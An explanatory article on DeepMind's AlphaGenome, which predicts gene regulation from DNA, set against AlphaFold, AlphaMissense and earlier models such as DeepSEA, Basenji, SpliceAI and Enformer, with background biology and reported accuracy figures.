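# AlphaGenome, AlphaFold and the competition to model the human genome

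## What AlphaGenome predicts, and the ideas needed to follow it

AlphaGenome is an AI model that predicts how a stretch of DNA controls the activity of genes, and how a change in that DNA would alter this control. Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, built it. On 28 January 2026 the journal Nature published the paper describing it, *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (2026), by Žiga Avsec, Natasha Latysheva and colleagues. The same day DeepMind released the model's code and its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Until then, scientists could use the model only through an online interface, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind open-sources AlphaGenome medical research model* (2026) reported. The code is open source, so anyone may use it, including companies, but Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters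 Terms of Use* (2025) restrict the weights, and every prediction made with them, to non-commercial work by universities, public bodies and similar organisations.

AlphaGenome's name recalls AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins and won two of its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Scientific American's *Google DeepMind unleashes new AI to investigate DNA's 'dark matter'* called the new model "a successor of sorts". To judge that description, readers need to know each model's inputs and outputs, and enough biology to understand them.

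### Genes, RNA and proteins

DNA has two strands, each a chain of four kinds of chemical letter, A, C, G and T. A on one strand pairs with T on the other, and C pairs with G. Each of these pairs is called a base pair. A thousand base pairs is a kilobase (kb), and a million is a megabase (Mb). The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. *AlphaGenome Atlas* (Kohli and Avsec, 2026) gives the share that codes for proteins as about 2%. AlphaGenome takes in 1 Mb at a time, about 1/3,000 of the genome.

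To make a protein, a cell first copies a gene into RNA, a molecule related to DNA and used as a temporary transcript. The cell's machinery then moves along the RNA three letters at a time. Each triplet specifies one of twenty amino acids or signals the end of the chain. The growing chain of amino acids folds into the shape that lets the protein do its job.

Between the copying and the translation comes splicing: the cell cuts sections out of the RNA and joins the remaining ends. By cutting in different places it can get many proteins from one gene, in some cases hundreds. Errors here cause spinal muscular atrophy and some forms of cystic fibrosis, as Avsec and Latysheva (2025), in *AlphaGenome*, point out. No simple pattern of letters marks the places where a cell should cut. Biologists have spent decades listing them, and The New York Times (2026) reported that their lists still disagree.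 (The press release on AlphaGenome in Nature Asia's *Genomics* (2026) describes splicing as "the cutting and rearranging of genomes". That is a slip. The DNA stays whole, and only the RNA copy gets cut.)

### How DNA controls a gene from a distance

A nerve cell and a liver cell in the same person carry the same DNA but differ in gene expression, meaning how much RNA each makes from each gene. The instructions for gene expression lie mostly in non-coding DNA, the 98% of the genome that does not code for proteins.

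The main regulators of gene expression are transcription factors, proteins that attach to specific short patterns of DNA letters. Some attach right beside the start of a gene. Others attach to an enhancer, a stretch of non-coding DNA that raises a gene's expression. An enhancer can act on a gene thousands or even millions of letters away because DNA folds into loops that can bring the two close together. DNA also winds around spools of protein called histones, and where it winds tightly, transcription factors cannot reach it. Biologists call DNA and its packing proteins chromatin, and they call it open chromatin where the packing is loose.

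The same enhancer can be active in one cell type and inactive in another, depending on which transcription factors the cell contains and which regions of its DNA are open. Transcription factors are themselves products of genes, so the genes a cell expressed earlier can affect which ones it expresses now.

TAL1 is a good example, and DeepMind used it to demonstrate the model. This gene helps immune cells mature and then shuts down. In some patients with a leukaemia of those cells, the letters that encode the TAL1 protein are unchanged, but a few extra letters about 8 kb from the gene create a new binding site for a transcription factor called MYB. TAL1 then switches on permanently and the cells multiply out of control.

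### From a measurement to a track

Laboratories measure these steps separately. To measure RNA, researchers extract it from cells, read the letters of many short fragments, and find where in the genome each fragment matches. The more active a gene is, the more fragments match positions within it. To find open chromatin, they add an enzyme that can reach the DNA only where the packing leaves it exposed, and count the places where it has acted. To measure protein binding, they use an antibody to pull out one chosen protein with the DNA still attached, then identify that DNA. To measure contacts, they join pieces of DNA that lie close together in the nucleus and count how often each pair appears.

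Each procedure produces counts for places in the genome. A track is the set of counts from one measurement in one cell type or tissue, laid out along the DNA and adjusted for how much material the laboratory sequenced. Google DeepMind's *Model output metadata* defines it as "one channel in one condition". The binding of one transcription factor in liver cells and its binding in kidney cells are therefore separate tracks. A contact map has the form of a grid because each of its counts belongs to a pair of places.

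The first version of AlphaGenome predicts 5,930 human tracks. The table groups them by what the laboratory measured.

| Measurement | Laboratory methods | Finest step along the DNA | Human tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA made from genes | RNA-seq | 1 letter | 667 |
| Where copying into RNA starts | CAGE, PRO-cap | 1 letter | 558 |
| Open chromatin | DNase-seq, ATAC-seq | 1 letter | 472 |
| Chemical marks on histones | ChIP-seq | 128 letters | 1,116 |
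| Transcription factor binding | ChIP-seq | 128 letters | 1,617 |
| Splicing | RNA-seq and existing lists of splice sites | 1 letter | 1,472 |
| DNA contacts | Hi-C, Micro-C | 2,048 letters | 28 |

The unevenness comes from the training data, which DeepMind took from large public projects such as ENCODE and GTEx. Those projects measured some things in hundreds of tissues and others in a dozen. A cell type that nobody had assayed has no track in this version.

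JBrowse is a program for viewing genomes. Its *AlphaGenome predictions* gives a worked example, using the model's output for the 1 Mb around the gene TAL1 in two laboratory cell lines. TAL1 is on in K562, which descends from a leukaemia of red-cell precursors, and off in GM12878, a line of immune cells. The neighbouring gene STIL has predicted RNA in both. GM12878 also has peaks of predicted open chromatin in places where it makes no RNA, so one kind of track cannot replace another. AlphaGenome's tracks show what an experiment "would have produced", as JBrowse puts it, whereas ordinary tracks in a genome viewer show laboratory measurements.

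A model trained to predict tracks from DNA sequence is called a sequence-to-function model. "Function" here refers only to molecular activity that a laboratory can measure, not directly to health or disease.

### Variants, and why the guilty one is hard to find

A variant is a difference from the reference genome, the standard sequence that laboratories compare other genomes with. Two people's genomes differ at millions of places. When a variant falls in the coding 2% of the genome, the triplet code shows which amino acid changes, if any. Most variants associated with common diseases lie in non-coding DNA, which has no such code.

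One way to find out what they do is to compare people. Suppose researchers take blood from a thousand donors, read their DNA and measure the expression of one gene. At one position, the DNA letter is usually A but sometimes G. Everyone has two copies of the chromosome, so a person can have zero, one or two Gs. If average expression is 10 units in people with no G, 12 in those with one and 14 in those with two, the researchers have found an eQTL, a place in the genome where variants are associated with differences in a gene's expression.

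They have not found the cause. Parents pass on chromosomes in long blocks, so nearly everyone with that G may also carry a particular T 3 kb further on, and a dozen other variants nearby. All of these variants show the same association with expression, in steps of 10, 12 and 14. One may be the causal variant, which produces the effect, while the rest are only inherited with it. More donors help only if some of them carry one variant without the other. *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, the DeepMind paper by Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues on the model's successor, adds that such studies have little statistical power for rare variants and mostly cover the few tissues that are easy to sample.

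Statisticians can narrow down the candidates by estimating the probability that each variant in a block is the causal one. *Multi-layered functional genomics prioritizes candidate effectors and regulatory mechanisms of ankylosing spondylitis*, a study of an inflammatory disease of the spine, did this with four methods and kept five variants that scored above 0.5 in at least three of them. Two of the five scored 1.0, and the one in the gene ERAP1 scored 0.75, which leaves a one-in-four chance that a different variant is causal. The researchers then used AlphaGenome to predict what each of the five might do.

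That last step shows the appeal of a sequence-to-function model. People inherit variants in blocks, but a researcher using a model can change a single letter and compare the predictions for the two sequences. Laboratories can edit single letters in living cells too, though so far only at a limited number of places and in cell types that tolerate it. The model's comparison is only as reliable as its predictions. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, a review from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, warn that models which do well on unseen stretches of the reference genome can still be unreliable at predicting the effect of a change.

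### Three prediction problems

AlphaFold, AlphaGenome and the DNA language models in the supposed race to model the genome solve three different problems. AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. AlphaGenome predicts tracks from DNA. Several of DeepMind's rivals build DNA language models, which they train to predict DNA letters from the letters around or before them, without any laboratory measurements.

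The invented sequence ATGCTAGATAAG can illustrate the difference. A variant that replaces the A at position eight with a C changes the sequence to ATGCTAGCTAAG.

Suppose first that these letters belong to the coding part of a gene. The triplets ATG, CTA, GAT and AAG specify methionine, leucine, aspartic acid and lysine. The variant turns GAT into GCT, so alanine replaces aspartic acid. AlphaFold takes the amino acids as input, not the DNA, and returns a position in space for every atom in each of the two chains. Four amino acids are too few to fold into much; a real protein usually has hundreds. Cell type is not an input, so the prediction does not vary with it. If the twelve letters lie in non-coding DNA, they specify no amino acids, so AlphaFold has no input.

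The same letters could instead lie in an enhancer. The AGATAA in the middle is a pattern that the GATA family of transcription factors attaches to, and the variant breaks it. A sequence-to-function model predicts every track twice, once for each version of the sequence. In red-cell precursors, which depend on a GATA protein, the predicted open-chromatin signal might add up to 39 with the original letter and 9 with the new one. AlphaGenome 2 scores such a pair by adding 1 to each sum, dividing the altered sum by the original, and taking the logarithm to base 2, according to Google DeepMind's *How variant scoring works*. The score here is log₂(10/40) = −2, a fourfold drop. In a cell type without GATA proteins, the sums might be 4 and 4, and the score log₂(5/5) = 0. The real calculation starts from 1 Mb of sequence and, for open chromatin, adds up the signal over 501 letters centred on the variant.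 For expression, it compares predicted RNA over the coding and other retained sections of each gene in the window, so a broken enhancer can change the score of a gene some distance away. The user gets a long list of scores, each tied to a measurement and a cell type.

A DNA language model returns something much barer. Given the first seven letters, ATGCTAG, it might assign the eighth a probability of 0.40 for A, 0.10 for C, 0.15 for G and 0.35 for T. The variant is then a quarter as probable as the original, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is −1.39. To grade a whole sequence, *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* (2025) averages the logarithms over all the letters:

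mean log-likelihood = (1/n) × Σ log p(letter *i* | the letters before it)

In a sequence of twelve letters, the variant would lower the average by about 0.12 if the other eleven kept their probabilities. In practice, the probabilities of the four letters after it would also change, because the sequence before them is different. The result measures how unusual the new letter would be, given the genomes in the training data. It doesn't show which gene or cell type the variant affects, or the direction of the change.

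That can still be informative, because evolution tends to remove harmful changes, and a letter that almost never varies probably has a function. The approach has worked very well for proteins, but less well for the DNA that controls genes. Nagai and colleagues explain that evolution constrains a protein's sequence fairly tightly, whereas in an enhancer it acts on the output, and many different sequences give much the same output. Only a few of an enhancer's letters matter, so a model that must predict all of them spends most of its training on ones that don't. They report that in human control regions, language models trained on whole genomes often capture less than sequence-to-function models do. But language models can train on any species with a sequenced genome, while sequence-to-function models need laboratory measurements, which the first AlphaGenome has only for human and mouse.

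These differences bear on both of the claims that surrounded the publication in Nature. AlphaFold predicts one kind of answer, a structure, and CASP, a long-running public contest, compared its predictions with experiments. AlphaGenome makes thousands of predictions for each stretch of DNA, most of which change with the cell type, and Nagai and colleagues find no test of comparable standing in its field. This leaves open how far AlphaGenome resembles AlphaFold, in what it does and in what it has achieved, and whether companies and institutes are in a race at all when their models solve different problems and there is no agreed way to rank them.

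## 2018 to 2024: how AlphaFold succeeded, and what DeepMind built on it

A protein's chain of amino acids folds into its working shape by itself, sometimes within milliseconds. In his speech accepting the 1972 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, Christian Anfinsen proposed that the sequence of amino acids fully determines this shape. If so, a computer should be able to work out the shape from the sequence, a task biologists call the protein folding problem. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) cites a 1969 estimate by Cyrus Levinthal that a typical protein has 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, far too many to check one by one.

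Laboratories can instead measure a protein's structure. Some grow a crystal of the protein and work out the positions of its atoms from the way it scatters X-rays. Others freeze the protein and image it with electrons. One structure can take months or years of work, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). By 2020 the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, held about 170,000 measured structures, while biologists knew some 180 million protein sequences.

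### A contest with hidden answers

In 1994 John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, to find out which prediction methods worked. Every two years its organisers collect proteins whose structures a laboratory is about to measure, or has just measured but not made public, and send teams only the sequences. Teams usually have three weeks to return their predictions, which independent assessors then compare with the measured structures. The assessors do not know whose prediction they are scoring, according to *Blind Evaluation of Hybrid Protein Structure Analysis Methods based on Cross-Linking*.

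CASP's main score is the global distance test, or GDT. The assessors lay the prediction over the measured structure as closely as they can and find the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.) The score is the average of the four percentages:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

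If a prediction places 60% of a protein's amino acids within 1 Å of their measured positions, 80% within 2 Å, 95% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, it scores 83.75. A score above 50 usually means the overall fold is right. Moult's informal threshold for matching an experiment is about 90, not 100, because measured structures contain errors too.

DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018, when the contest had 43 hard targets, for which there was at most a distantly related structure to copy from. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020) reports that AlphaFold predicted 24 of them with high accuracy, compared with 14 for the next best method. High accuracy meant a score of at least 0.7 on the TM score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the overall shapes match. An earlier DeepMind paper on the same contest, *Protein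 structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*, uses GDT instead and reports an average of 61.4, with only 11 of the 43 targets at 70 or more. The first AlphaFold was clearly the best entry, but it got the fold right more often than the details.

In 2020 DeepMind returned with AlphaFold 2, a completely redesigned program. Its median GDT was 92.4 over all targets and 87.0 on the hardest ones. Jumper and colleagues reported a median backbone error of 0.96 Å, against 2.8 Å for the runner-up. Those figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of each chain; DeepMind's announcement gave an average error of about 1.6 Å. The organisers, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), reported in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* that AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 on about two thirds of the 96 targets, and that another group did better on only four.

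At this level of accuracy, a mismatch between a prediction and the laboratory's structure could be the laboratory's error. For one protein, the best predictions fitted the laboratory's raw data better than its own structure did. Other mismatches came from limits of the method. One target was a piece of a bacterial flagellum whose shape depends on the copies packed around it, and the contestants had only the sequence of one copy.

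### From a sequence to a shape

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for related proteins, mostly from other species, and lining up their sequences so that matching positions share a column.

| Species | Position 12 | Position 30 | Position 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | lysine (+) | serine | glutamate (−) |
| Mouse | lysine (+) | alanine | glutamate (−) |
| Chicken | glutamate (−) | serine | lysine (+) |
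| Zebrafish | glutamate (−) | alanine | lysine (+) |

Positions 12 and 47 are far apart on the chain, yet they change together, and their electric charges are always opposite. They probably touch in the folded protein, where opposite charges attract. A change at one would weaken the fold unless the other changed to match. Position 30 varies independently of both, so there is no similar evidence that it touches either one.

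In 1994, researchers proposed using these correlated changes to predict contacts, but the method worked badly for years. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that from 2000 to 2014, only about 20% of the most confident predictions of contacts between amino acids far apart in the chain were right. Better statistical methods raised this to nearly 50% in 2016, and deep learning raised it to about 70% in 2018.

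The first AlphaFold belonged to that 2018 wave. Its neural network used the aligned sequences to estimate, for every pair of amino acids, how probable each possible distance was. A separate procedure then bent the chain to make the whole set of distances as probable as possible. In simplified form, it minimised

V = −Σ log p(distance between *i* and *j*)

where the sum runs over all pairs. If the network gives a distance of 6 Å a probability of 0.5 and a distance of 12 Å a probability of 0.05, the first adds 0.69 to V and the second 3.00, so the procedure pulls that pair towards 6 Å.

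AlphaFold 2 replaced both stages with one network that DeepMind trained as a whole. The network works on two tables. One holds the aligned sequences, with a row for each protein and a column for each position. The other has a cell for every pair of positions, which stores information about how they relate in space. Each block in a stack of 48, which DeepMind named the Evoformer, updates both tables.

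The blocks rely mainly on attention. For each entry in a table, the network calculates how relevant certain other entries are and mixes in their information in proportion to that relevance. Training determines what counts as relevant. Correlated changes in the alignment update the pair table, which in turn helps determine which columns of the alignment the network combines. Another kind of update works on three positions at a time, because the distances between them must be consistent. If A is 5 Å from B and B is 5 Å from C, then A and C cannot be more than 10 Å apart.

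The network then produces the 3D structure, treating each amino acid as a rigid triangle that can move freely. All the triangles start at the same point, facing the same way, and the network shifts and turns them in repeated steps. It can break the links of the chain as it does so, which lets every part of the protein adjust at once. Training penalises any breaks that remain at the end. A smaller network sets the angles of the side chains, the parts of each amino acid that stick out from the backbone. The result is then fed back in at the start, and the whole network runs again.

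Jumper and colleagues extracted a provisional structure after every block, which gave them 192 structures over four passes. For one bacterial protein, the right fold appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19, the structure changed several times and settled only near the end.

Last, AlphaFold 2 attaches a confidence score from 0 to 100 to each amino acid. This score, pLDDT, estimates how well the distances around that amino acid will agree with an experiment. DeepMind checked it on 10,795 protein chains from structures released after those in the training data. The line that best fitted the results was

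actual score = 0.997 × predicted score − 1.17

so chains with a predicted score of 80 had an actual score of about 78.6 on average. Individual chains strayed from the line (the correlation was 0.76), but a biologist could see which parts of a prediction to trust before anyone had measured the protein.

DeepMind trained the network on structures that the Protein Data Bank had released by the end of April 2018. It also used an early version of the network to predict structures for about 350,000 proteins whose structures were unknown, and added the confident predictions to the training set. The main training took about eleven days.

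None of this simulates the physics of folding, and some scientists objected when the contest's organisers, Kryshtafovych and colleagues, declared the problem solved, "at least for single, ordered, proteins". The critics argued that a real protein folds without access to its relatives' sequences, and that AlphaFold gives the final shape but not the path to it. The organisers replied that accuracy in the 2020 contest hardly depended on the number of related sequences, even for the hardest targets, but DeepMind's larger tests found that accuracy dropped substantially with fewer than about 30. The organisers also argued that a protein needs no special path, because its energy falls steadily as it folds. The dispute matters much more to people who want to understand folding than to a biologist who needs the structure of one protein.

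### A structure for almost every known protein

DeepMind published AlphaFold's method and code in July 2021. Its secrecy before then had caused some friction, because CASP expects winners to explain their methods at its conference in as much detail as a published paper, and DeepMind had not. The delay may not have slowed the field much, because David Baker's group at the University of Washington had by then reported similar accuracy with its own program.

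That same month DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) opened a free database of predictions. It began with over 360,000 structures from 21 organisms, including humans, according to the paper that introduced it, *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*. Decades of experiments had determined structures for 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, as Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) noted in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*. In July 2022 the database grew to more than 200 million structures, covering nearly every catalogued protein. By September 2026 its website offered over 260 million.

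*AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 4.5 million people had used the site by late 2025. Some researchers used predictions to finish measuring protein structures. Andrei Lupas, a CASP assessor, said AlphaFold's models let his group determine a structure it had been unable to solve for nearly a decade.

The database also went out of date. Its structures were based on protein sequences as known in April 2021. *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database* (Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues, 2025) found that 631 of 20,504 human entries conflicted with the sequences of June 2025. An update in November 2025 brought the database up to date.

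DeepMind is no longer alone in the field. In May 2026 an open-source atlas made with the program ESMFold2 far exceeded AlphaFold's coverage, as Callaway and Naddaf (2026) reported in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*. In August news outlets reported DeepMind's decision to break up the AlphaFold team. Randolph explained in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that AlphaFold had largely accomplished its task and that researchers elsewhere were already continuing the work.

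### AlphaFold 3 and the Nobel Prize

Most proteins work by attaching to something else. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published in May 2024, predicts the structures that proteins form with DNA, RNA, metal ions, and small molecules such as drugs. Given a transcription factor and a short piece of DNA, it can predict how the two fit together, but not whether a nearby gene will become more active.

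AlphaFold 3 devotes less of its processing to the aligned sequences than AlphaFold 2, but it is still less accurate for proteins with few known relatives. It also builds the structure differently, by diffusion. During training, the developers add random noise to the true positions of the atoms, and the network learns to recover the originals. To make a prediction, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) report in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that diffusion can produce plausible structure in parts of a protein that are actually floppy. They reduced this problem by adding predictions from an older AlphaFold version, which shows such parts as long, loose loops, to the training data.

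In the paper's comparisons, AlphaFold 3 was substantially better than specialised programs in all but one category. On 428 measured pairs of a protein and a small molecule, it beat Vina, a standard program for fitting drugs to proteins, even though Vina started with the protein's measured shape. The RNA results were less favourable and covered only ten targets, from a later CASP round. On those, AlphaFold 3 did better than the best fully automatic AI entry but not as well as the best entry with help from human experts.

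In October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry jointly to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and John Jumper "for protein structure prediction". Baker received the other half for designing new proteins. The Academy's announcement, *They cracked the code for proteins’ amazing structures* (2024), gives AlphaFold 2 as the reason for Hassabis and Jumper's half. More than two million people in 190 countries had used the model by then.

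### AlphaMissense: from structures to variants

By then, DeepMind had also adapted AlphaFold to predict which missense variants are harmful. A missense variant is a change of one DNA letter that replaces one amino acid in a protein with another. The average person carries more than 9,000, most of them harmless. About 71 million are possible in the human genome, and experts have classified roughly 0.1% of those as harmful or benign, according to Google DeepMind's *A catalogue of genetic mutations to help pinpoint the cause of diseases* (2023).

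AlphaMissense, which DeepMind released in September 2023, gives each variant a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be harmful. Cheng, Novati and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Accurate proteome-wide missense variant effect prediction with AlphaMissense*. The paper's last author, Žiga Avsec, is also the first author of the AlphaGenome paper.

AlphaMissense started from AlphaFold's trained network, which already combined related sequences with the structure around each amino acid. DeepMind then trained the network further on a new task, with labels from populations of humans and closely related primates. It labelled variants that are common in these populations as benign, since evolution tends to remove harmful ones, and labelled unseen variants as harmful. The harmful label is crude, because researchers have found only about 4 million of the 71 million variants in living people,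 so many of the unseen ones must be harmless but rare. AlphaMissense does not predict how a variant changes the protein's shape, so its users get a score but no new structure.

DeepMind turned the scores into classes by choosing cut-offs that gave 90% precision on a database of known disease variants. It classed 57% of all possible missense variants as likely benign and 32% as likely harmful, and left 11% as uncertain. The 89% in DeepMind's headline is the share of variants that AlphaMissense classified, not its accuracy. If the 90% precision held for all of the roughly 63 million classified variants, about 6 million would be in the wrong class, and most of those have no expert classification to check against.

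AlphaMissense did well on average in outside tests. Ljungdahl, Kohani and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaMissense is better correlated with functional assays of missense impact*, compared AlphaMissense and 38 other predictors with laboratory measurements of what variants do to proteins. AlphaMissense matched the measurements better than earlier programs did. It can fail badly on single genes. *Making sense of missense*, a review of such predictors, describes a study in which AlphaMissense called 15 of 18 variants in the gene IRF6 harmful, although experiments had shown all 18 to be benign. In another gene, CPA1, variants that disable the protein's main function don't cause the disease in question, but AlphaMissense often flagged them. Damage to a protein does not always make a person ill, and the score cannot reliably distinguish the damaging variants that cause disease from those that don't.

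DeepMind put all the predictions online for free. It later built them into the AVI score, a single number used to rank variants across the whole genome by predicted effect.

### The conditions of the success

AlphaFold 2 needed new ideas about neural networks, but DeepMind also picked a problem that suited it unusually well. Four conditions stand out.

1. There was one well-defined target. The input is a sequence and the right answer is a set of positions for the atoms, so anyone can state the error of a prediction in ångströms. This holds for proteins that settle into one shape, which is why the CASP organisers limited their verdict to "ordered" ones.

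2. There was a large and trusted set of measured answers. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, stresses that AlphaFold was built on decades of experimental work. The Protein Data Bank had gathered the results in one public archive, and they were accurate enough to serve as the truth in training and in testing. Public collections of sequences without structures mattered too. When DeepMind removed two of them, AlphaFold 2's mean GDT in the contest fell by 6.1 points.

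3. There was a blind contest, with outside judges and a score that existed long before DeepMind entered. An episode from early in the pandemic shows how much this was worth. CASP's members predicted the structures of ten coronavirus proteins that nobody had measured, and used their best methods for estimating accuracy to choose among the predictions. Laboratories later measured two of the ten. AlphaFold's predictions were by far the most accurate, yet only one of the methods had put an AlphaFold prediction first, and for only one protein. Without measured answers, the experts could not reliably tell which predictions were best.

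4. Anyone could look up the results. A biologist with no computing skills could search for a protein, see its predicted structure free of charge, and read from the confidence score which parts to rely on.

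## 2015 to 2024: the first models that predict gene activity from DNA

AlphaGenome takes most of its design from an older family of models that predict gene regulation, rather than from AlphaFold. Many of these models came from researchers at Princeton, Harvard, the sequencing company Illumina, and Calico, a company that studies ageing and, like DeepMind, belongs to Alphabet. Avsec and Latysheva say that AlphaGenome builds on Enformer, which DeepMind and Calico published in 2021.

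### The first convolutional networks

A Princeton group presented DeepSEA in *Predicting effects of noncoding variants with deep learning-based sequence model* (2015). The model takes in 1,000 letters of DNA and returns 919 probabilities for the middle 200 letters, one for each track in its training data. The tracks cover transcription factor binding, open chromatin and chemical marks on histones.

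DeepSEA is a convolutional network, a type that had already worked well on images. It contains filters, which are small tables of weights that each describe a short pattern. The network slides each filter along the DNA and, at each position, adds up the weights for the letters there. For example, a filter could give a weight of 1 to each correct letter of TGACTCA, a pattern that the AP-1 transcription factors attach to, and 0 to any other letter. An exact match would score 7, and TGACTTA would score 6. Later layers apply filters to these scores, so they can detect combinations of patterns and the distances between them. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the laboratory measurements, so the developers don't have to supply the patterns.

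The Princeton group kept two chromosomes out of training and tested DeepSEA on them. The group measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model scores a random true site higher than a random false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The median AUC was 0.958 for transcription factor binding and 0.923 for open chromatin.

DeepSEA had been trained only on the reference genome, so variants were a harder test. The group collected 57,407 variants where the two copies of a chromosome in the same cells had different DNA letters and one copy was measurably more open than the other. On the 6,726 variants where DeepSEA predicted the clearest difference, it correctly identified the more open copy over 95% of the time.

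A year later, *Basset* (Kelley, Snoek and Rinn, 2016) described a Harvard model that takes in 600 letters of DNA and predicts whether the chromatin is open in each of 164 cell types. Its mean AUC was 0.895, compared with 0.780 for the best earlier method. Of its 300 first-layer filters, 45% matched binding patterns that biologists already knew from separate experiments. Basset also used the letters around a pattern. Among test sequences that all contained the AP-1 pattern, it separated open sites from closed ones with an AUC of 0.86, compared with the 0.5 that the pattern alone would have given.

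These numbers somewhat overstate the models' performance, because closed sites vastly outnumber open ones. With a threshold strict enough that only 20% of its positive calls were wrong, Basset found 20% to 35% of the open sites.

David Kelley then moved to Calico and, with colleagues there, at Harvard and at Google Brain, built a model for much longer sequences, called Basenji. *Sequential regulatory activity prediction across chromosomes with convolutional neural networks* (Kelley, Reshef and colleagues, 2018) describes the model. Basenji takes in 131 kb of DNA and divides it into bins of 128 letters. For each bin, it predicts the strength of the signal in 4,229 tracks, rather than a yes or no. Some of the tracks come from CAGE, which measures gene expression by counting the starts of RNA molecules.

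On genes outside the training data, Basenji's predicted expression had an average correlation of 0.85 with the measurements. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means no relation, and −1 means one falls as the other rises.) But for the quarter of genes whose expression varies most between cell types, the correlation was only 0.27. Basenji was much better at identifying genes that are active in most cells than those that make cell types different.

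### SpliceAI

Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, published SpliceAI in January 2019 with collaborators in San Francisco and at Stanford. SpliceAI's only task is to estimate, for each letter of a gene, the probability that the cell starts a cut there, ends a cut there, or does neither. It bases each estimate on the 10,000 surrounding letters.

*Predicting splicing from primary sequence with deep learning* (Jaganathan, 2020) reports an accuracy of 95% for SpliceAI. If the test genes contain N real splice sites, this is the share of the model's N top-scoring positions that are correct. Most of the improvement over older tools came from long context. With only 80 letters of DNA, a window typical of those tools, accuracy was 57%, according to *Artificial intelligence in clinical and genomic diagnostics*.

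SpliceAI scores a variant by the largest change in splicing it predicts nearby. Illumina examined RNA from people with autism who had new mutations that SpliceAI predicted would disturb splicing, and found the disturbance in 21 of 28 cases. Some of the other seven predictions may also have been correct, because the RNA came from blood-derived cells and the relevant tissue is probably the developing brain. SpliceAI also missed many variants that substantially affect splicing. It detected 71% of those near exons, the sections of a gene that the cell keeps, and 41% of those deep inside the sections that the cell cuts out.

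SpliceAI showed that a model could predict splicing accurately, to the exact DNA letter. This was possible partly because the model needed only 10 kb of context, far less than the distance between many genes and their enhancers.

### Enformer

DeepMind began the project that led to AlphaGenome in 2019, The New York Times reported. The project's first product was Enformer, in 2021. *Effective gene expression prediction from sequence by integrating long-range interactions* (Avsec, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) describes Enformer as similar in design to Basenji2, a successor of Basenji. Kelley from Calico co-wrote the paper, as did John Jumper and Pushmeet Kohli from DeepMind, so members of the AlphaFold team contributed to Enformer.

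*Cross-species regulatory sequence activity prediction* gives Basenji2's input as 131,072 letters, but the model could use only the DNA within about 20 kb of a gene's start to predict that gene's expression. A convolution combines neighbouring positions, so information from far away has to pass through many layers. Only 47% of the enhancers that experiments had confidently linked to a gene lie within 20 kb of it, compared with 84% within 100 kb.

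Enformer extends the reach to 100 kb with attention, the mechanism described above for AlphaFold 2. It works in three steps:

1. Seven rounds of convolution each halve the number of positions. The input of 196,608 letters becomes 196,608 / 2⁷ = 1,536 positions, each of which stands for 128 letters.

2. Eleven layers of attention follow. In each layer, every position can draw on all the others, so an enhancer 90 kb away can affect the position at the gene's start in a single step. How much a position takes from another depends partly on the distance between them.

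3. The network drops 320 positions at each end, which have little DNA on one side of them, and predicts 5,313 human tracks or 1,643 mouse tracks for the remaining 896.

Enformer's main similarity to AlphaFold 2 is its use of attention, a technique from language processing. Unlike AlphaFold 2, Enformer does not take aligned sequences from related species as input or predict a 3D structure.

On genes it had not trained on, Enformer's average correlation with measured expression was 0.85, up from 0.81 for Basenji2. Avsec and colleagues estimated from repeated experiments that the best possible result was about 0.94, so Enformer closed (0.85 − 0.81) / (0.94 − 0.81), or nearly a third, of the gap. (The original Basenji's 0.85 came from different data and a different calculation. Enformer's gain was twice as large as the gain from Basenji to Basenji2, which would put Basenji at roughly 0.79 on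 the same scale.)

The improvement on variants was smaller. When the developers used Enformer's output to separate eQTL variants that were probably causal from ones that probably weren't, the mean AUC rose from 0.729 to 0.747. Enformer did better at finding enhancers. Two earlier studies had suppressed more than 10,000 candidate enhancers in K562 cells to see which affected a gene. Using only the DNA sequence, Enformer identified the real enhancers about as well as a leading method that relies on measurements from the cells themselves.

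When DeepMind trained a version of Enformer limited to Basenji2's range, its accuracy dropped a lot, which suggests that the extra reach helped. Karollus, Mauermeier and Gagneur (2023) found a smaller benefit in *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters*. They blanked out the outer parts of the input and ran the finished model on what was left. With just 1,001 letters around a gene's start, Enformer still explained about two thirds as much of the variation in expression as it did with the full input. The outermost two thirds of the input added about 1%.

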